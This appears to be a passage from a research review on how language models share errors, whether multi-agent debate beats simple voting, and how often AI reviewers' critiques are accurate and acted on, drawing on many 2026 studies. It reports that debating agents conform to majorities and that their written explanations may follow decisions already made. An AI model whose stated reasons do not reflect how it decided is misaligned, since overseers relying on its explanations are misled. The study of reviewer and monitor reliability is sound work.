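Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked Claude Sonnet and two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs. Some events may have been in the training data, so Spiro also calculated the correlation without the 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and it was 0.78.

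Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise, but the correlation alone doesn't establish this. Each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, so two models' errors on the same questions are correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happen, and two forecasters independently pick probabilities at random with an average of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 points, which is more direct evidence of a shared bias.

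A similar problem affects Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 openly available models. It measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1. The average errors of two models on each question had a correlation of 0.83. But every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This shared trend raises the correlation, because even models that answered "one million" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Removing the trend lowered the correlation to between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on the method.

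Most of the overlap therefore remained, at least in these models, which were fairly small (3 to 72 billion parameters) and ran with extended reasoning switched off.

### Wrong answer keys and tempting options

A model's answer can also be marked wrong because the answer key is incorrect. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined answers that physics benchmarks had marked as errors, and attributed 63 per cent of the cases they audited to faults in the benchmarks. Such faults inflate measured agreement on mistakes most among the best models. Suppose 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong key, and the models' real mistakes are unrelated. Two models that are actually right 95 per cent of the time would then give the same answer on about 87 per cent of the questions where the key marks both wrong. For two models that are right 60 per cent of the time, the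 figure would be 35 per cent.

The link between accuracy and shared error is the finding most vulnerable to faulty answer keys. Both rankings in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* draw on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 6.5 per cent of its questions contain an error.

Faulty answer keys explain less of the overlap on Fermi questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of the 529 questions because the models agreed with each other but were far from the official answer. For four of these questions, the answer could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing the 29 questions lowered the models' typical shared error by only 5 per cent, from 1.41 to 1.34 powers of ten.

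Even when the answer key is correct, one wrong option may be much more tempting than the others. If 80 per cent of the models that answer wrongly choose that option and the rest split evenly between the other two wrong options, two wrong models will agree 66 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they chose evenly among all three. The average of 60 per cent on HELM could therefore result from tempting wrong options, without any special similarity between particular models.

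Tieman and Markou corrected for this with 38 models, some of them from 2026, on ten benchmarks including GPQA-Diamond. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question leads models to the same wrong answer, then calculated how much overlap this would produce if the pair's mistakes were otherwise unrelated. The pairs averaged about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is that expected overlap and 1 is the maximum. The remaining overlap is small compared with the raw agreement rates.

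This correction is necessary for finding two models that are unusually alike, but not for predicting the result of a vote. If a question misleads most of the models, the vote will be wrong whatever the reason they were misled.

### Prompts, seeds and answer letters

Models may also make the same mistakes because researchers prompt them in the same way. Fortuna and Bertalanič used two versions of their instructions in different runs. In one model, this difference alone produced a correlation of up to 0.65 between teammates' errors, even after adjusting for question difficulty. When they compared answers only within the same run, the correlation was close to zero in every model.

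Models may also choose the same wrong answer because they prefer certain answer letters. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA-Diamond questions and found that GPT-4.1 and its smaller version chose "D" only about 15 per cent of the time, whichever answer was there. For the comparison with Claude, Ding therefore calculated how often the models would match if each kept its own mix of wrong letters but spread them randomly over the questions. The result was 27 to 38 per cent, compared with the observed 50 to 71 per cent. This suggests that shared letter preferences do not explain the overlap, although plausible wrong options still could.

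Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether some questions form groups that models tend to get right or wrong together, beyond what overall skill and difficulty explain. Questions that need the same piece of knowledge should form such a group if models lack that knowledge. When a single model answered the questions repeatedly, such groups appeared only if all the questions in a run shared the same random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt.

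Ali then gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models, moving each question's options through all four positions. The clearest group followed the letter of the right answer rather than the content of the questions. Much of it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81 per cent of the time. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions, the remaining pattern was barely significant, and it disappeared when Ali kept only one of each set of closely related releases, such as Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. This weakens the claim that models share specific gaps in their knowledge. But the analysis sets aside how hard questions are in general and ignores which wrong answer a model gave, so it does not contradict the finding that models often fail on the same questions.

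Open questions remove the answer letters and trap options found in multiple-choice tests. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on problems from MATH-500. Every model failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2 per cent. On GPQA-Diamond questions in open form, all the models tested failed on 12.7 per cent, though a panel of five language models marked these answers and could have shared errors of its own. Problems that every model fails are also the most likely to have a wrong answer key. If the keys are correct, no vote among these models can produce the right answer to those problems.

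### Choosing a reviewer from another model family

Choosing a reviewer model from a different company than the model it reviews reduces the overlap in their mistakes only slightly on average. Chen compared 15 models on a mixture of tests and found that their patterns of right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. On Fermi questions, they were 0.833 and 0.825, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

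In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. Leading commercial models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading commercial models and openly available ones was only 0.07, but the open models were less accurate. Correlated errors also limit the benefit of large panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes by the effective-number formula. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of items.

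*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested the choice of model family more directly. Its hypothesis was that an auditor from the Gemma family would share fewer errors with a judge from the Qwen family, but the Gemma judge's errors resembled the larger Qwen model's more closely than the smaller Qwen model's did. The combination of models with errors least like the judge's improved the most, by 10 points, while the one with errors most like the judge's gained 3. The best results came from pairing a model that tended to withhold a verdict with one that tended to give one, and the two did not have to come from different families. The paper tested only six combinations, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

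Some evidence favours mixing models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the faults reported in two reviews by one model overlapped by 52.2 per cent, compared with 37 to 46 per cent for reviews by different models. A second model may therefore find faults that the first missed, but the extra findings could also be false alarms. In the Fermi study, teams of five different models with similar accuracy had errors 6.6 per cent smaller than teams of copies of one model. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

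Choosing a reviewer for accuracy can thus conflict with choosing one for independence. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. One possible reviewer also gets 20 wrong, including 15 of the same ones. It can correct 5 of the agent's mistakes, but it may also raise false objections to 5 of the agent's 80 right answers. Another reviewer gets 30 wrong but shares only 10 of those errors with the agent. It can correct 10 mistakes, but it may also raise false objections to 20 right answers. The second reviewer is the better choice only if someone can tell its correct objections from its false ones.

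A developer can measure these numbers by giving both models tasks that have carefully checked answers and are as close as possible to the real work. This is a better guide than which company made each model. When no checked answers exist, the models' writing may help indicate how much their errors overlap. Tieman and Markou measured how well a file-compression program could shrink ordinary texts from two models together, after allowing for how often each character appeared. The pairs whose texts differed most had about half as much excess overlap in their errors as the pairs whose texts differed least. The relationship was weak across all pairs, and they have not tested whether choosing models this way makes a team more accurate.

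### Long research tasks

Most of these measurements concern short questions that a model answers alone, without tools. An agent on a research task can run a calculation, look up a source or repeat an experiment, so two agents that would get the same benchmark question wrong might both find the answer. But the same faulty material can mislead agents that share no misconceptions, as in the example of the leaked test. Benchmarks also measure errors before the models have read each other's work, and discussion can make those errors more alike.

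Deciding what counts as the same mistake is also harder. One agent might use a contaminated dataset while another makes a programming error, and both might report a gain that does not exist. Their conclusions would match, but a reviewer would need different skills to find each fault. Researchers would have to compare the faults as well as the final results, as Brilliant, Knight and Leveson did with the student programs.

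Measuring how often research agents fail on the same projects would require many completed projects. Knight and Leveson could run their programs on a million inputs, whereas a research project may take an agent days and produce a single result. If two agents both failed on the same 5 per cent of projects, researchers would need about 450 projects with checked outcomes to measure that rate to within 2 percentage points.

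## Experiments that compare discussion with a simple vote

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose three agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise over three rounds. If their final vote is more accurate than a single agent, the improvement may not come from the discussion, because three agents already benefit from voting and each has had three more attempts at the question. A fair experiment therefore uses the same models and questions throughout and compares a vote on the first answers with a vote on the last. It also includes agents that revise their own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's. The accuracy gap between the two votes measures the combined effect of discussion and extra thinking, and the gap between the debating agents and those revising alone measures the effect of reading peers' answers.

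Computation is harder to equalise. The debate above produces twelve answers, while the first vote uses only three. If errors were independent and each answer had a 70 per cent chance of being right, a vote among three would be right 78 per cent of the time and a vote among eleven 92 per cent. Correlated errors would shrink that gain, but a debate that narrowly beats a vote among three answers could be less accurate than a vote that uses as much computation as the debate. The experiments below mostly use the smaller vote, which favours debate.

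### Votes and debates on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues gave five agents, all copies of the same model, seven sets of questions: arithmetic, school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The agents debated for two, three or five rounds. Depending on the setup, each agent read all the others' answers, each read only some of them, or a central agent combined them.

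| Average accuracy over the seven sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, all read all, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, all read all, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate, each reads some, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate through a central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote had the highest average for both models. Increasing the discussion from two rounds to five lowered the average in five of the six combinations of model and layout. This fits the earlier counting model, in which discussion makes errors coincide.

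Much of the gap between Qwen's vote and its debate comes from arithmetic, where the vote got 99 per cent right and the fully connected debate got 76 per cent after two rounds and 67 per cent after five. On the other six sets, the vote and the two-round debate both averaged about 73 per cent. Llama's vote still led by about 2 points with arithmetic excluded. Choi and colleagues give no margins of error for votes or debates, and some differences are tiny. On formal logic, Qwen's debate beat the vote by 55.6 to 54.0 per cent, a difference of two questions out of 126.

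With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the best debate scored within half a point on school mathematics and tied on sentence completion. A single 32B agent solved only 75.7 per cent of the mathematics problems, fewer than the smaller 7B model. This suggests that the program could not read some of the agent's answers, a fault that a vote among five agents would largely hide. Giving the agents different personas helped debate slightly in medicine, where the best version scored 84.2 per cent and the vote 82.4, a difference of five questions out of 272.

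### Wrong unanimity and error correlation

These experiments had no control in which agents reflected alone. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) added one. The study used 2,400 questions on knowledge, moral judgement and the handling of harmful requests, 1,700 of which have a reference answer. Some reference answers are behaviours, such as refusing a request, so "accuracy" here covers more than facts. Three copies of a model first answered separately. In the debate arm, they then read one another's answers for three rounds. In the reflection arm, each agent received the same messages with its peers' answers removed.

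| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity, debate minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Correlation between agents after reflection | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Correlation between agents after debate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Wrong unanimity is the share of questions on which all three agents end with the same wrong answer. It rose from 6.6 per cent under reflection to 9.8 per cent under debate for Qwen, and from 11.8 to 19.2 per cent for Llama. Debate's accuracy gains over the first vote were much smaller, and Llama's was within the margin of error. Debate was clearly more accurate than reflection only for Llama, mainly because Llama's agents got worse when they reflected alone.

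Although Llama's average gain was small, debate raised its accuracy on the safety questions from 73.9 to 78.1 per cent and lowered it on the knowledge questions from 75.7 to 71.6 per cent. On the knowledge questions, the agents were unanimously wrong 22.9 per cent of the time after debate, compared with 11.0 per cent after reflection.

These figures exclude questions with numerical answers and those where the program could not read every agent's first and last answer. Unreadable answers are most common in the first round, and counting them as wrong would have tripled debate's apparent gain to about 3 points. Earlier comparisons may be distorted in the same way. Choi and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens (word fragments), which would have cut off 28 to 50 per cent of Qwen3.5-9B's responses before the final answer.

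The correlations in the table follow from the effective number of voters that Batra and colleagues report, using the formula given earlier. After three rounds of debate, three agents were worth 1.07 independent voters in every model, compared with 1.27 to 1.62 after reflection. In a longer run of twelve rounds on 600 questions, the debating agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters on questions where the agents had initially disagreed, and the reflecting agents 1.70 to 2.10. Between 94 and 99 per cent of the debating groups had become unanimous, compared with about 36 per cent of the reflecting groups.

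Correlation rises whenever agents converge, including on right answers, so a rise doesn't by itself mean that decisions have become worse. But convergence can mislead anyone who treats agreement as confirmation. By the twelfth round, 99.3 per cent of Qwen's debating groups agreed across all 600 questions, so agreement could hardly help a user pick out the doubtful answers.

The same problem can arise with models from different companies. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate for two rounds. Their figures imply that, on one test of 332 two-option questions, unanimous groups were right 84 per cent of the time and two-to-one majorities 86 per cent. An answer that all three models agreed on after the debate was therefore no more reliable than one that only two supported.

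### Starting in a correct or an incorrect majority

Batra and colleagues found that when three agents began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases. For Qwen, the figure was 76 per cent both when the group ended up right and when it ended up wrong.

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) tracked individual agents as they solved logic puzzles. Each puzzle has several players, and each player is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). The agents must work out each player's role from the players' statements. Each agent first assigns all the roles independently. The agents then discuss one player at a time, and each decides whether to change its answer for that player.

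An agent that began a discussion in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97 per cent of the time, whichever model it used. An agent that began in an incorrect majority ended with the right answer far less often. The rate was 34.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0 per cent for GPT-5 mini, and only 3.6 per cent for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its teams.

These figures reflect question difficulty as well as conformity, because majorities tend to be wrong on hard questions, which an agent might also fail without any peers. Batra and colleagues' control, in which agents reflected alone, helps to separate the two. When the first majority was wrong, debating groups ended unanimous on the same wrong answer 76 per cent of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54 per cent for Qwen and 43 per cent for Llama when agents reflected alone. Hard questions and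 agents' tendency to keep their first answers therefore account for much of the persistence, and reading peers' responses added 22 percentage points for Qwen and 33 for Llama.

In the logic puzzles, team composition mattered more than the rules of the debate. Wu and colleagues found that three strong agents beat three weak ones at every level of difficulty. Mixing different strong models improved results modestly further, but changing the order or length of the discussion made almost no difference for a weak team. In a regression over 745 puzzles, the accuracy of the first answers was the best predictor of the final result. Larger teams also did better, but the fourth agent added was the strongest available, so the estimate mixes the effects of size and strength.

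Debate appears far more effective in this study than in the others. The share of puzzles the group solved completely rose from 17.3 to 69.3 per cent with four players and from 3.3 to 36.0 per cent with eight. These gains are too large to be due to chance, but the study did not test agents reflecting alone, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. A supervisor such as GPT-5 also settled ties in the final vote.

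The first vote was also unusually poor. Before the discussion, individual agents solved an average of 35.3 per cent of the four-player puzzles, twice the share that the vote got right. Weaker agents probably outvoted a stronger one that had the right solution. Discussion may help such a team because the strong agent can explain its reasoning, but a designer who knows which agent is strongest could just use its answer.

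### What changes an agent's answer

In Choi and colleagues' theory, agents only count the answers they see. To test whether real agents do more than that, Batra and colleagues showed them parts of a message from a peer that disagreed. For Qwen, the peer's bare answer typically multiplied the odds of the peer's answer against the agent's own by about 1.8, while the reasoning without the stated answer multiplied them by about 3.7. Agents therefore respond to arguments as well as to the number of peers giving each answer, so a good argument can persuade them, but a bad one can have the same influence.

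The label on a message also matters. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two messages without changing the text, so that a peer's answer appeared as the agent's own earlier answer and the agent's appeared as the peer's. This typically multiplied the odds in favour of the relabelled peer's answer by 2 to 4, depending on the model. In a separate test, calling the peer a professor had less effect than saying that it had a strong record on similar questions. Both descriptions were invented, so an unearned reputation would presumably have as much effect as an earned one.

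Some agents seemed to settle on a new answer before giving any reasons for it. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answer and made them choose after reading the messages but before writing anything. During debate, the forced choice matched the new answer Qwen later gave in 65.4 per cent of its changes, compared with 22.3 per cent when Qwen reflected alone. The corresponding rates were 52.4 and 35.4 per cent for Llama, and 48.5 and 12.6 per cent for Gemma. The explanation in a debate transcript may therefore come after the decision, which makes it weak evidence of why an agent changed its answer.

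### Measured correction and corruption rates

In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026), two models, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B, answered multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, machine learning and networking. Each then read the other's reasoning alongside its own and answered again. Sakib and Das counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong, so both rates can be calculated directly.

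| Model and subject | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, cybersecurity | 20 of 23 (87%) | 1 of 35 (3%) | 60.3% → 93.1% |
| Gemma-2, cybersecurity | 5 of 7 (71%) | 2 of 51 (4%) | 87.9% → 93.1% |
| Phi-3, machine learning | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 104 (2%) | 94.5% → 98.2% |
| Gemma-2, machine learning | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 105 (2%) | 95.5% → 97.3% |
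| Phi-3, networking | 11 of 16 (69%) | 3 of 82 (4%) | 83.7% → 91.8% |
| Gemma-2, networking | 5 of 9 (56%) | 6 of 89 (7%) | 90.8% → 89.8% |

Overall, agents corrected 77 per cent of their wrong answers and changed 3 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. Gemma-2's accuracy in networking still fell slightly. It started with almost ten right answers for every wrong one, but was only about eight times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, so it lost more right answers than it gained.

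Only Phi-3's gain in cybersecurity is clearly too large to attribute to chance. If corrections and corruptions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as Phi-3's 11 to 3 in networking would occur about 6 per cent of the time, and the remaining splits are even less conclusive. Sakib and Das also did not test agents that reconsidered their answers alone. Phi-3 might have corrected some of its 23 cybersecurity mistakes on a second attempt without help from Gemma-2.

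### Protecting right answers

Choi and colleagues estimated how much a debate could gain if no right answer were ever lost. They froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71 to 83 per cent. A real system can't do this, because it would need to know the right answers in advance. The rule can also raise the score through luck, since an agent keeps every correct guess and tries again after every wrong one.

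Two practical versions treated the majority's answer as correct. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, an agent adopted the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time. Both raised average accuracy after two rounds to about 76 per cent, just below the 76.9 per cent achieved by a vote without debate.

### Confidence reports

Showing agents how confident their peers are, so that they can give more weight to the surer ones, has helped little. In the logic puzzles, it raised the share of correctly identified roles by an estimated 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.7, so the effect may be zero. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier method that attaches an uncertainty score to every message. Across four models, the method's average accuracy ranged from 6.8 points below that of a vote to 1.5 points above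 it.

Training the agents to report and use confidence worked better. On six benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues compared a five-round debate among five trained agents with a vote. Debate scored higher by an average of 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but the vote used untrained models, so the training itself may have helped. They also trained agents to pick the best answer without reporting confidence. When both versions started from varied answers, the agents that reported confidence did better by 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. None of these scores has a margin of error, and differences of this size could easily change in another run.

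### Diverse starting answers

Zhu and colleagues tested their method of selecting varied starting answers by choosing five out of ten. The share of questions with at least one correct starting answer rose from 79 to 91 per cent for Qwen and from 74 to 90 per cent for Llama. Yet debate was only 0.7 points more accurate than a simple vote for Qwen and 1.1 points more accurate for Llama. On MMLU, debate was more than 2 points less accurate than the vote for both models.

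Variety among the starting answers does not guarantee that the right one is chosen. Zhu and colleagues found that gains from debate were larger when the starting answers were more varied, but the correlations were only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. These correlations are statistically significant because the sample included 26,624 debates, but they explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in those gains.

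### Keeping dissenting messages

Nguyen and colleagues try to stop repeated majority answers from drowning out other views. Before each round, a separate agent picks the messages that differ most from each other and from the majority. The debaters see only those messages, unedited, along with uncertainty scores and the result of the last vote. In tests on four small models, with four agents and up to two rounds, this method beat a vote by an average of 5.9, 2.7, 1.1 and 2.6 points, respectively.

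These gains are uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues report the better of the two debate rounds, which favours debate because the vote has only one result. Their results also vary considerably between runs. Qwen2.5-3B scored 79.7 per cent on arithmetic with their method and 73.0 per cent with a vote, but the standard deviations over three runs were 6.0 and 4.3 points, so the 6.7-point difference could be due to chance.

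More worryingly, the vote's scores differed between experiments, even though a vote on first answers can't depend on who reads whom afterwards. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B's vote scored 49.4 per cent in the experiments where all agents read all others and 60.4 per cent in those with fewer connections. This unexplained 11-point gap is larger than any of the average gains.

It's also unclear how much the disagreement itself contributes. Nguyen and colleagues tested the opposite rule, which keeps the most similar messages, with two models on two sets of questions. It beat ordinary debate in all four cases. It scored about 7 points below the original rule on arithmetic, but at most about 1 point below it on formal logic. Part of the benefit may come from shorter prompts or from the added information about votes and uncertainty.

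Some of their results favour discussion over voting. On formal logic, Falcon3-7B scored 57.7 per cent with ordinary debate and 49.4 per cent with a vote, each with a standard deviation of 2.0. This 8.3-point difference is well outside the variation between runs. Keeping dissenting messages raised the debate score by another 1.3 points, which is within that variation.

### Overturning a majority

In their study, He and colleagues left the debate unchanged and changed how the system counts the result. Across their six benchmarks, 686 of 1,754 debates ended in a two-to-one split, and the lone agent was right in 175 of them. Always siding with the lone agent would have given the wrong answer in the other 511, but a rule that sided with it in only those 175 cases would have raised accuracy by 10 percentage points.

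He and colleagues trained a program based on decision trees to look for such cases. It uses 22 features of the debate, including how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the lone agent held its position, and quality scores from GPT-4o. The program overturned 48 majorities, 39 correctly and 9 wrongly, for a net gain of 1.7 points. When GPT-4o read the debates and chose a side itself, it overturned 164 majorities, 70 correctly and 94 wrongly, for a net loss of 1.4 points.

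With 48 reversals, sampling error alone is about 0.8 points either way. The measured gain is probably too high, because He and colleagues set the program's threshold separately for each benchmark, using the same predictions they scored it on. A single threshold for all six benchmarks reduced the gain to 1.1 points, but they also chose that threshold after seeing the results. The gain stayed positive in 20 repetitions with different random seeds, but these reused the same debates, so they don't show how the program would do on new questions.

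The program did best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its reversals were correct, compared with three of five on common-sense questions. A lone agent that finds a calculation error can point to a specific line, whereas several answers to a common-sense question may seem plausible.

### From short questions to research work

When questions are short and have known answers, researchers can count every time an answer changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong, which is rarely possible with research tasks. They can also repeat a debate thousands of times, changing one part of a message and keeping everything else the same. The evidence that agents give in to majorities, and that agreement after a debate is a weak sign of accuracy, depends on such controlled experiments.

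But in all these experiments, every agent had the same question and no evidence of its own, so a peer could offer a better argument but not a new fact. In the example of the leaked test, one agent might search the training data and find the 80 test questions while the other four read only the report. That agent would lose a vote four to one, but in a discussion it could show the others what it had found. The experiments may therefore understate the value of discussion among agents that have done different work.

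Voting also works only when a program can compare the answers. Research agents produce plans, analyses and drafts, which are seldom similar enough to count as votes for the same answer. Choi and colleagues tested debate on news summaries and found that the best agent's score barely changed between rounds. Their score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so it wouldn't show whether the debate had removed a factual error.

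Mistakes also differ in their consequences, but a benchmark counts a lost right answer and a missed correction equally. In a research project, giving way to a false objection might lead to an afternoon of extra checks, while accepting the false 4 points could misdirect every later experiment. A team might then reasonably accept a higher corruption rate in return for more corrections, as long as someone tests the disputed claims before dropping them.

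Most of the models in these studies were small, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the commercial ones were mainly cheaper versions. Stronger models may judge arguments better, but they also start with more right answers that discussion could change to wrong ones. An experiment closer to research would give one agent the code, another the training data and a third the test results, then compare a vote on their separate conclusions with a vote taken after they shared their findings.

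## Experiments on whether criticism is accurate and whether it is acted on

The debate experiments count how many answers change, but few record whether a peer had pointed out a real mistake. A group may correct little because its critics are poor or because good criticism has no effect. Designers need to know which, because a better critic will not help if the agent that wrote the answer ignores it.

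### Five steps from error to repair

Criticism improves a piece of work only if the work contains an error, a reviewer notices it, the critique correctly identifies it, the author changes the work in response, and the change fixes the error. Precision and recall measure the reviewer's performance. Precision is the share of objections that concern a real error, and recall is the share of errors that the reviewer objects to.

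A reviewer can be right in most of its objections and still leave most errors uncorrected. Suppose it reads 1,000 answers, of which 400 are wrong, and objects to 300 of the wrong answers and 50 of the right ones. Its recall is 75 per cent and its precision 86 per cent. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the 300 justified objections name the actual fault, that the agent that wrote the answer changes it after 35 per cent of those, and that 40 per cent of the changes succeed. About 34 answers are then corrected (300 × 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.4), which leaves 92 per cent of the errors in place.

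Higher precision would not by itself increase the number of repairs. Removing the 50 false objections would raise precision to 100 per cent but leave the number of repairs at 34, whereas doubling the author's uptake would double it. Higher precision does limit the damage from false objections. If the author accepts 10 of them and abandons a right answer each time, the net gain falls from 34 answers to 24.

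### A reviewer in a chain and peers in open discussion

In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured most of these steps on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. They compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. In the first, a chain, a planner sets out an approach, an executor produces an answer, and a reviewer either approves it or sends it back with a diagnosis. In the second, an open discussion, three peers propose and discuss answers, and all three must approve an answer before the group submits it. Both teams had up to three attempts at each problem. Another copy of the model compared each submission with the reference answer and gave the team a hint if the submission was wrong.

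| | Chain with reviewer | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that concern a wrong answer (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers that draw an objection (recall) | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Justified objections after which the answer changes (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Changed answers that become right | 15.1% | 30.6% |
| Justified objections that lead to a repair | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers that survive a false objection | 92.1% | 70.8% |
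| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The chain had the more precise reviewer, but its executor kept the same wrong answer after two-thirds of the justified objections. Criticism repaired about 4 per cent of the wrong answers in the chain and 25 per cent in the discussion, calculated by multiplying recall, uptake and the success rate of changes. Uptake explains only part of that gap. If the chain's executor had changed its answer as often as the discussion group did, with its own success rate unchanged, 14 per cent of justified objections would have led to a repair, which is half the discussion's rate.

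An objection has very different force in the two designs. In the chain, the executor receives the reviewer's message in a separate "advice" field and can still write the same answer again. In the discussion, an objection blocks the unanimous approval the group needs, and the objector can propose a replacement answer. The 93.5 per cent figure therefore reflects these rules as well as the agents' response to argument.

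Yang and colleagues count an objection as justified whenever the answer is wrong, whether or not the critique identifies the right fault. This matters in one of their examples, a problem about the largest starting value that keeps a sequence from growing without limit. The executor answered 1. The reviewer correctly objected that slightly larger values also work and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), but the system still submitted 1. Yang and colleagues present this as a good correction that the system failed to use. The proposed value was also wrong, though. The correct answer is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, which is very slightly larger, so accepting the proposal would have replaced one wrong answer with another.

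The discussion's responsiveness also did harm, because its peers often objected to right answers. The published rates imply that they objected to about half of the right answers they reviewed, compared with about a fifth in the chain. Over the whole experiment, justified objections led to roughly 1,490 repairs in the discussion, while false ones spoiled about 840 right answers. In the chain, the figures were about 270 and 70. Together, all changes during review, including those that followed no objection, produced a net gain of 6.7 percentage points in the discussion and 5.8 in the chain. Much of the discussion's lead in accuracy probably arose before review, when it had three peers proposing answers and the chain had one executor.

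A single agent with three attempts solved 78.8 per cent of the problems using about 48,000 tokens per problem, while the chain team used 400,000 and the discussion team 616,000. Yang and colleagues did not compare either team with a vote among independent answers that used the same amount of computation, so their results do not show that criticism was the best use of the extra tokens. On the two easiest difficulty levels, teamwork added at most about 2 points.

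### Attempts to raise uptake

Yang and colleagues then changed how the critique reached the executor. In one version, the executor had to begin its reply with a sentence acknowledging what the reviewer had noted, which it could do without changing its answer. Uptake fell from 33.6 per cent to 17.5 or 20 per cent (the paper gives both figures), and final accuracy fell from 85.2 to 82.5 per cent.

Another version placed the critique in the executor's main working text, next to its current answer, and raised accuracy to 86.3 per cent. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that more direct presentation helps, because uptake was higher than in the acknowledgement version. But uptake was 23 to 25 per cent, below the original chain's 33.6 per cent, and the share of justified objections that led to a repair was also slightly lower. The gain in accuracy must have come from something else, perhaps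 better answers before review.

More rounds of review in the chain also brought accuracy to 86.3 per cent and raised the share of right answers lost to false objections from 8 to 18 per cent.

The clearest evidence that uptake is not a reliable measure of quality comes from a smaller run with a different model. On 835 of the problems, teams of Gemma 3 27B agents again took up far less criticism in the chain (9 per cent) than in the discussion (74 per cent). This time, however, the chain solved more problems, 65.6 per cent against 58.7 per cent for the discussion, which also did worse than a single agent (60.5 per cent). Responding to criticism helps only if the criticism is good and the agents can tell what to do about it.

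### Errors that peers were in a position to catch

A reviewer's recall also depends on the information it has. *ExComm* (2026) estimates how many errors agents could find just by comparing their claims. Four copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite worked separately on mathematics problems from the AIME competition and on questions from GAIA, a test that requires web searches and work with files. Critic models with access to reference solutions then identified errors in each agent's record and, for each error, checked what the other three agents had established by the same step.

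| What the other three agents had done | AIME | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| All had made the same error | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| None had mentioned the point | 22.9% | 19.4% |
| At least one had made a different claim | 71.5% | 67.0% |

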